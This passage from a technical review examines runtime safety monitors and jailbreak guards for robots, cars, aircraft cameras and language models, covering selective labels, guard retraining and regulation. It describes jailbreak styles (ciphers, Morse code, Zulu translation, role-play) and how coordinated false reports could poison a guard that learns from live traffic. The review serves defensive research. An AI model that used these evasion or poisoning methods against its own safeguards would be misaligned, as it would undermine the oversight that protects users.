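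Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 episodes. The guard raises an alarm in 200, of which 80 would have failed. Of the 800 episodes without an alarm, another 40 fail. The true failure rate is 12%, the guard's recall is 67%, and its precision is 40%.

If the guard stops all 200 episodes, the records contain 800 outcomes and 40 failures, so the failure rate appears to be 5%. The guard's recall looks like zero because it missed every recorded failure. If an operator instead counts each stopped episode as a prevented failure, recall is 83% and precision is 100%. There is no way to tell from the recorded outcomes which recall figure is closer to the truth.

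Retraining can make a monitor worse. The simplest approach, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls naive, trains only on the cases that the system let through. The training data would then include no recent examples of the situations that most deserve an alarm. If older data lose weight over time, the monitor could gradually stop detecting those situations.

SFF's threshold rule would have a similar problem. If every alarm stops the robot, the only successes on record are episodes without an alarm. Each of these lowers the threshold by 0.005, and nothing raises it. After 100 such successes, the threshold has fallen by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guard stops many more episodes and even more outcomes go unobserved.

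### Recovering the missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is silent operation, in which the monitor logs its alarms and nobody acts on them. This reveals every outcome but gives no protection, so it suits cases where failures do little harm or another safeguard is in place.

A random audit gives up less protection. If the guard lets a random tenth of the episodes it flags continue, then in the example 20 of the 200 continue and about 8 fail. Each audited episode counts as ten, so the estimate is about 80 failures among the flagged episodes. Adding the 40 failures among the unflagged episodes gives the correct total of 120. Without the weighting, the count would be 48 failures in 820 episodes, or about 6% instead of 12%.

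The audit lets through eight failures that the guard could have prevented, and it gives only a rough estimate, since eight failures in 20 is compatible with a true rate from 19% to 64%. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates this trade-off to bandit problems, named after slot machines, where a gambler learns how well a machine pays only by playing it. The audited cases also have to be chosen at random, because staff who pick which alarms to override will tend to pick the ones that look harmless.

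Statistical correction can't always replace an audit. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard methods for biased samples often fail on selectively labelled data, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. For example, reweighting can't correct for a type of case that never gets a label, because there are no labelled examples of it to weight. The paper suggests using experts' judgements as labels where the experts consistently agree.

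*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to help with missing outcomes, since one may release a case that another would have stopped. If two robot sites use different thresholds, the more permissive site could supply outcomes that the stricter one lacks, but only for scores between the two thresholds and only if the sites handle similar tasks.

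Jadhav and colleagues simulated a generous audit in which half of the alarmed episodes continued. SFF's AUROC changed by −0.004 to +0.006. When they counted each continued episode twice to make up for the missing ones, it changed by −0.019 to +0.002, so the weighting did not visibly improve ranking. They withheld outcomes only from the last layer, so the test does not show how missing outcomes affect the falling threshold. In simulation, wrong outcomes did more damage than missing ones, and flipping a fifth of the outcomes lowered AUROC by 0.006 to 0.038. On the real runs, where outcomes were scarce, losing half of them lowered AUROC by 0.060.

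This problem is often easier to solve for language models than for robots. A developer can run a blocked prompt through the model privately and have a reviewer read the answer, without showing it to the user. To find out whether a robot would have dropped a cup, the developer has to let it try, either in the real world or in a simulator.

### Expanding a few attacks into a training set

A guard's developer may have only one or two examples of a new jailbreak. An early remedy, from November 2024, was to have a language model write more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six attack strategies, such as writing the request in a cipher. They used a language model to produce about 1,000 imitations per strategy, each aimed at other harmful requests, and fine-tuned a guard on these imitations and on harmless chats.

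Across three models of that period, the success rate fell by 99.6% for the same attacks and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as those using Morse code instead of the original cipher. When the guard trained on repeated copies of the original examples instead of imitations, attacks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when it trained on the full set.

Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the test for refusals used WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training examples. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may partly have learned what WildChat looks like. Their approach also assumes that someone can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, so it is little help if a single answer can cause a disaster.

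*AdaptiveGuard* automates the discovery step. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar if the prompt's activations are further from those of typical safe and unsafe prompts than 99% of the training data, and then trains on it with LoRA. In its own test on ten types of jailbreak, it flagged 95.5% of the attacks. For a new type, it typically needed two updates to reach its best detection rate, which was usually 100%. Harder attacks, such as prompts translated into Zulu, took longer.

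Judging by its published precision, the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, fewer than 3% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. But the researchers trained only on jailbreaks that the guard had flagged correctly, so their results don't show what happens when harmless prompts are labeled "unsafe" in the training data.

The method was much less sensitive in Sangfor's test. It triggered on only four types of threat, and for those it flagged 20% to 60% of the examples.

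### Forgetting and false refusals

An update can make a guard miss attacks it used to catch or block more harmless prompts. A test that contains only attacks can't reveal the second problem, because a guard that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

After the updates, the guard in *AdaptiveGuard* had an F1 of about 85% on 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts of the old kind, within 0.4 points of its earlier level. With ordinary fine-tuning instead of LoRA, F1 was 80%. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the positive class, a guard that flagged all 954 prompts would also score 80%. The fully fine-tuned guard may therefore have been flagging nearly everything, which is plausible because every update used an unsafe prompt. The LoRA version avoided that extreme, but without a separate false-positive rate it is hard to know how many safe prompts it flagged.

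*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how Sangfor updates its guard. For each new threat, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. In the gambling round, the harmless ones were all hard negatives, such as requests for help to stop gambling. The process then keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, along with a sample of the easy ones. The table compares the original guard with the version trained on each threat.

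| New threat | Recall before and after | False-positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that facilitate gambling | 42.6%, 98.9% | 17.8%, 1.5% |
| Attacks written as role-play | 97.4%, 97.7% | 66.9%, 1.7% |

When the researchers left the easy examples out of the gambling round, the false-positive rate was 8.8% instead of 1.5%.

To limit forgetting, Sangfor starts each round from the same base model and trains it on the examples kept from all rounds. It deploys a new version only if F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and no more than five points below the previous version's on any earlier threat. After six rounds, F1 on the first threat was 96.2%, compared with 96.7% when the guard first learned it. Scores on six general benchmarks ended between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than at the start. Because each version is compared only with the previous one, small losses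 could add up over many rounds, though they didn't here.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026 the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples were weak in that language too.

### Why live traffic gives outsiders influence

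A guard that learns from live traffic gets some of its training data from attackers. They choose what to send, and if user reports serve as labels, they can influence the labels too. The guard might then learn to treat some harmful requests as ordinary or to block legitimate users. If the guard trains on its own labels, as in the weekly self-training on jailbreaks, it can learn to accept harmful requests even without false reports, because it labels the attacks it misses as harmless.

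Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, measured the effect of wrong reports in simulated deployments. (The lead author is a different Kim from the one who matched simulated driving failures to street images.) Their guard's weights never change. A language model turns reported mistakes into written rules, and the guard consults a broad rule only once enough reports support it. With $s$ supporting reports and none against, the cautious estimate of the rule's reliability is

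$$0.05^{1/(s+1)},$$

and it has to reach 0.55. Four reports give 0.549 and five give 0.607, so a rule needs five.

Without any rules, the guard's average F1 was 0.818. Learning from correct reports raised it to 0.962. When a random fifth of the reports were wrong, F1 was 0.917 with the evidence requirement and 0.854 without it. However, counting reports offers much less protection when people coordinate false reports, because they can make the reports agree, whereas random mistakes tend to contradict each other.

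Sangfor therefore has staff confirm each new threat before any training starts, and accepts the delay because this makes the process harder to manipulate. Every round of training starts from the base model, so its engineers can discard a bad update without carrying its effects into the next round. Attackers can still adapt, and Peng and colleagues point out that those who learn how a developer responds to new attacks may design the next ones around that response.

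## Testing whether a monitor adds safety and when to revalidate it

Recall and the false-positive rate measure how well a monitor separates failures from non-failures. An operator also needs to know how much harm each failure would do, whether the fallback prevents that harm, and what problems the alarms cause. A monitor with good error rates can still fail to prevent the worst accidents, or even cause new ones.

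### Measuring harm instead of errors

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, score what happens after each prediction in two ways. The safety return $R^S$ is high if the system stays out of danger, and the mission return $R^M$ is high if it makes progress with its task. They then compare the system alone ($f$), the system with its monitor ($f,m$), and an ideal system whose perception never errs ($f^*$). Over $n$ test cases, the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost are

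$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R^S_{f,m}(x_i) - R^S_f(x_i)\big],$$

$$RH = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R^S_{f^*}(x_i) - R^S_{f,m}(x_i)\big],$$

$$AC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[R^M_f(x_i) - R^M_{f,m}(x_i)\big].$$

The first two always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, so whatever the monitor doesn't remove shows up as residual hazard.

Suppose a car's camera system makes mistakes in four of ten test drives. Three of the mistakes would scrape a bumper, with a harm of 0.1 each, and the fourth would hit a pedestrian, with a harm of 1. An alarm stops the car and prevents the harm, but a false alarm ends a safe drive. Monitor A catches the three scrapes and raises no false alarms. Monitor B catches only the pedestrian case and stops one safe drive.

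| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Safety gain | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Residual hazard | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Availability cost | 0 | 0.10 |

Monitor A is far more accurate, but B prevents more than three times as much harm. The gap widens if the fallback is dangerous. If every emergency stop carries a harm of 0.3, because another car may hit this one from behind, A's safety gain falls to −0.06 and B's to 0.04. A then makes the car less safe than having no monitor, even though it is right nine times out of ten.

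Guerin and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in their own experiments. In one, a simulated car drives through a city and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor stops the car if the camera image has too little contrast or if a detected object appears implausibly. The researchers ran 53 simulations, most with image disturbances such as smoke, rain or sun flare. The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and raised false alarms on only 6.5% of frames. Over whole runs, however, it prevented half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%, because a single alarm ended the run and even a modest rate of false alarms per frame stopped most runs early. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which a real car can't do.

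In another experiment, a drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged as a classifier of landing sites, but only about a third when judged by where the drone finally came down. When the monitor rejects a good site and no other is available, the drone opens its parachute wherever it is, which may be over a road.

The framework's weak point is that someone has to put numbers on harm, and those numbers can determine which of two monitors ranks higher. But an ordinary accuracy score also involves such a judgement, since it counts every error as equally harmful. The test cases also have to appear in roughly the same proportions as in real use. A failure map doesn't meet this condition because it comes from a search for failures, so averaging over its entries would tend to overstate the safety gain and understate the loss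 of availability.

### Three kinds of monitor on a landing camera

Dario and colleagues used simplified versions of these measures to compare their three types of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the planned approach. The out-of-distribution monitor checked four properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor compared values near the network's output with those from correct detections.

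The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The first and last columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Rejections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain | 20.5% | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
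| Out-of-model-scope | 10.6% | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would be right 20% of the time. By that standard, the first two monitors added almost nothing on these images, while the third was nearly twice as good as chance. (This is a little harsh on the operating-domain monitor, whose job is to enforce the designer's limits whether or not the network would have coped.)

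Together, the three types of monitor caught 48% of errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude from this that they complement one another. However, three monitors with the same individual catch rates but unrelated alarms would be expected to catch 51%. The combination helps mainly because it rejects twice as many images.

The monitors' ranking changed when the researchers corrupted the images. With mild random noise, the network was still right on 68% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the out-of-model-scope monitor, which depends on that same network, caught only 6% of those errors.

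Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. Their measures may still overstate the monitors' performance because they score each image separately, as did the pedestrian evaluation with the more favorable results. The experiment doesn't show whether the monitors would have made any aircraft landing safer.

### Whether reading activations adds anything

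Probes need access to a model's internals and can break when the model changes, so it matters whether they detect failures that a simpler monitor would miss. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this on the driving systems LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path. They published failure labels for 61,432 samples, but the results below come from 4,439 validation frames for LaneSegNet and 5,119 for VAD.

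Three monitors were trained for each type of failure. The first used internal activations, the second used information visible from outside the model, and the third used both. For LaneSegNet, the visible information was the lanes it had drawn. For VAD, it was the car's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. The table gives the monitors' AUROC.

| Failure | Activations | Visible information | Both |
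|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes misplaced by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: path touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD: path passes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

A monitor that read VAD's activations reached an AUROC of 0.868, but this is not a strong argument for reading them, because a monitor that used only information visible from outside VAD reached 0.924. Advani and colleagues found no clear improvement from adding activations to the visible information for any failure on which they tried it.

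The second row might put the activations at an unfair disadvantage, because that failure is defined partly by the planned path. The last two rows avoid some of this problem, because their labels depend on information about road edges and other road users that the outside monitor doesn't receive. The outside monitor still predicted contact with the road edge better than the activations did. The two performed about equally on close passes, and neither predicted them well.

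The audit also shows that a high overall score can be misleading. One type of failure was a planned path whose final heading differed from the human driver's by more than 10°. A monitor given only the driving command had an AUROC of 0.795, because these errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, where the errors matter most, every monitor performed close to chance.

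The probes were small, Advani and colleagues tested only two systems, and the planned paths never controlled a car, so these results don't show that activations lack useful information. Gao points out that a fixed network computes its activations from its input, so they can't contain information about the outcome that the full input lacks. Activations can still make information in the input easier to extract or reduce the computation needed to extract it, but whether they do depends on the task and on how good the alternative is.

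Language models sometimes give the opposite result. On one benchmark of high-stakes requests, Gao found that adding activations to a monitor based on the wording raised recall from 38% to 64% at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On another benchmark, for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, recall rose from 61% to 72%, even though the comparison monitor used a 14-billion-parameter language model. Timing may explain part of the difference from driving, because VAD's planned path is available before the car follows it, whereas these two monitors had to give a score before the language model had written anything.

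### From a probe's score to an alarm

Gao focuses on the gap between a good ranking and a usable alarm. The table shows results on four tasks for monitors that combined activations with visible information. Gao set each threshold on separate data so that, with 95% confidence, false alarms would stay within the budget.

| Task | AUROC | Recall at 5% and 10% budgets | Actual false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
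| High-stakes requests | 0.957 | 64%, 74% | 0.7%, 2.3% |
| Requests the model will refuse | 0.935 | 72%, 78% | 2.4%, 9.1% |
| Agents obeying planted instructions | 0.799 | 3%, 58% | 0%, 20% |
| Browser tasks that fail | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

None of them reached the 80% recall that Gao had required at both budgets, and they fell short for different reasons.

On the first two tasks, the thresholds held but too many positive cases scored below them. More calibration data would not solve that, because the monitor needs a score that better separates positive cases from negative ones. AUROC can be a poor guide to finding one. In an exploratory test on the refusal task, training that focused on low false-alarm rates lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised recall at the 10% budget from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. At the 5% budget, the same approach lowered recall from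 72% to 57%.

On the third task, the threshold set on the calibration cases produced a false-alarm rate on the test cases that was twice the 10% budget. An activation-only monitor did about as badly, with false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, which would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. A low overall rate can also include a much higher rate on some tasks. The monitor that used only visible information had an overall rate of 2.7% at the 5% setting, but all of its false alarms came from tasks in the Slack messaging app, where the rate was 14%.

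The fourth task had too few independent calibration cases. To set any threshold with confidence $1-\delta$ that the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, a developer needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases. For a 5% budget and 95% confidence this is 59, the same number as for a 5% miss rate, and for a 1% budget it is 299. Gao had 23, all based on different task templates. Recording more steps or repeating the same tasks would have added rows to the dataset but no independent cases. The monitor therefore never raised an alarm. An operator who looked only at the false-alarm rate would have seen a perfect 0%.

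### What to retest after a change

Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply only to the system and operating conditions in the test. A change to either is therefore a reason to test again, but different changes can invalidate different parts of the monitor.

| What changed | What can go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | New failures appear and activations shift | Search for failures again, then measure recall and false alarms at the deployed threshold |
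| System prompt, prompt format or tools | Scores shift and the agent can fail in new ways | False alarms on harmless tasks in the new set-up, and failures that involve the new tools |
| Sensors or data pipeline | Inputs look different or arrive damaged | Ranking and threshold on new recordings |
| Users or operating area | The mix of cases changes and new attacks appear | False alarms on a recent random sample, and recall on recent attacks |
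| Threshold | Recall and false alarms both move | Both rates, counted per task |
| Number of steps or retries | Each task gives more chances for a false alarm | False alarms per task |
| Fallback | The same alarms have different consequences | Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost |

Some of these changes are easy to overlook because the model itself stays the same. Naveed and colleagues list missing values, wrong data formats and software bugs in the data pipeline among the causes of failures in use. A new camera driver could therefore make a monitor as unreliable as a new network could. Conversely, a better fallback can make an unchanged monitor more valuable. If the car in the worked example learned to pull over safely instead of stopping in its lane, monitor A would do some good instead of harm.

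After a model update, it makes sense to run the quickest checks first. Counting the monitor's alarms on stored harmless prompts needs no new labels. The next check is to run the monitor on labelled failures, because only they can show a loss of recall. A new failure search and a test with the fallback running take longest, but a developer who skips them knows only that the monitor still detects the old model's failures.

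### Why engineers struggle to specify a monitor

A retest needs a pass mark, which many engineers find hard to set. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Five had trouble deciding what a monitor should measure and what limits to set. Several monitors rely on the network's confidence, but the interviewees couldn't say how confidence relates to correct behaviour. A functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?"

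A failure map can help answer that question, since it lists actual failures. But four interviewees could see only what went into the network and what came out. One of them said the supplier had chosen this to protect its intellectual property. A carmaker in this position can't build a probe, and it may also struggle to tell which parts of its monitor an update has affected. The driving audit is somewhat reassuring here, because the outside monitors did well without internal access.

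The interviewees also described problems that don't appear in accuracy tables. A monitor in a car has to share a small computer with other software without delaying it. One engineer complained that a second check rejects some correct detections. Another objected to relying on the monitor alone for safety, because the network and the monitor should provide it together.

Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the study is nearly four years old. Five interviewees said that the safety standards they used gave little guidance on machine learning. The main car standard, ISO 26262, sets failure rates for hardware but not for software. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, so part of this complaint may be out of date.

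### How regulators and developers handle updates

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced by Springlex, 2024) requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, to check that it still complies with the law. This "post-market monitoring" could reveal that a runtime monitor has decayed, but the article doesn't specify a recall, false-alarm rate or retest interval for runtime monitors.

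An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. Providers will still need a monitoring plan, but the European Commission will issue guidance with a template, rather than a binding template, by September 2, 2027. It is less clear when the monitoring duty starts. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applying to some product-related systems since August 2, 2026, well before the rules on what those systems must achieve take effect.

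The amendment also comes close to requiring some providers to hand over a failure map. If another company becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system, for example by modifying it substantially, the European Union now expressly requires the original provider to inform that company about "known limitations and failure modes". Where relevant, the original provider must also give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The law doesn't specify how detailed the information must be, so a short list of weaknesses might satisfy it but be useless for training a monitor.

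Most of the detailed rules are not out yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one technical standard for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has appeared. IPEX lists guidelines on substantial modification and on post-market monitoring as still in preparation. Those guidelines may settle whether replacing a guard or moving its threshold counts as a substantial modification.

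Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. Instead, the Commission has to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under the aviation law. Aviation engineers have tended to avoid the problem of change by assuming that the model stays fixed. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by experts from companies including Airbus, Thales and Renault, considers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. That was a reasonable first step, but it leaves out monitors that keep learning from outcomes, such as the robot monitor that refits its last layer after each episode.

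By contrast, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration since December 2022 to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should describe each change, explain how it will be tested and assess its risks. For a monitor, such a plan might let the manufacturer reset the threshold after each software update if the monitor performed acceptably on a fixed set of 299 harmless cases and an agreed set of failures. The manufacturer would have to choose the pass mark before seeing the results, which would make a bad result harder to excuse.

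Some guard developers already do something similar. Sangfor limits how much worse a new guard may do on earlier threats, which is a pass mark of this kind, but the limits apply to updates of the guard, not of the model it protects. A developer could also do a silent run on real traffic, like the one Anthropic used for its newest guard, after every model update, since it needs no labels. The run would reveal a jump in refusals, but the developer would still need fresh attacks to find out what the guard had stopped catching.
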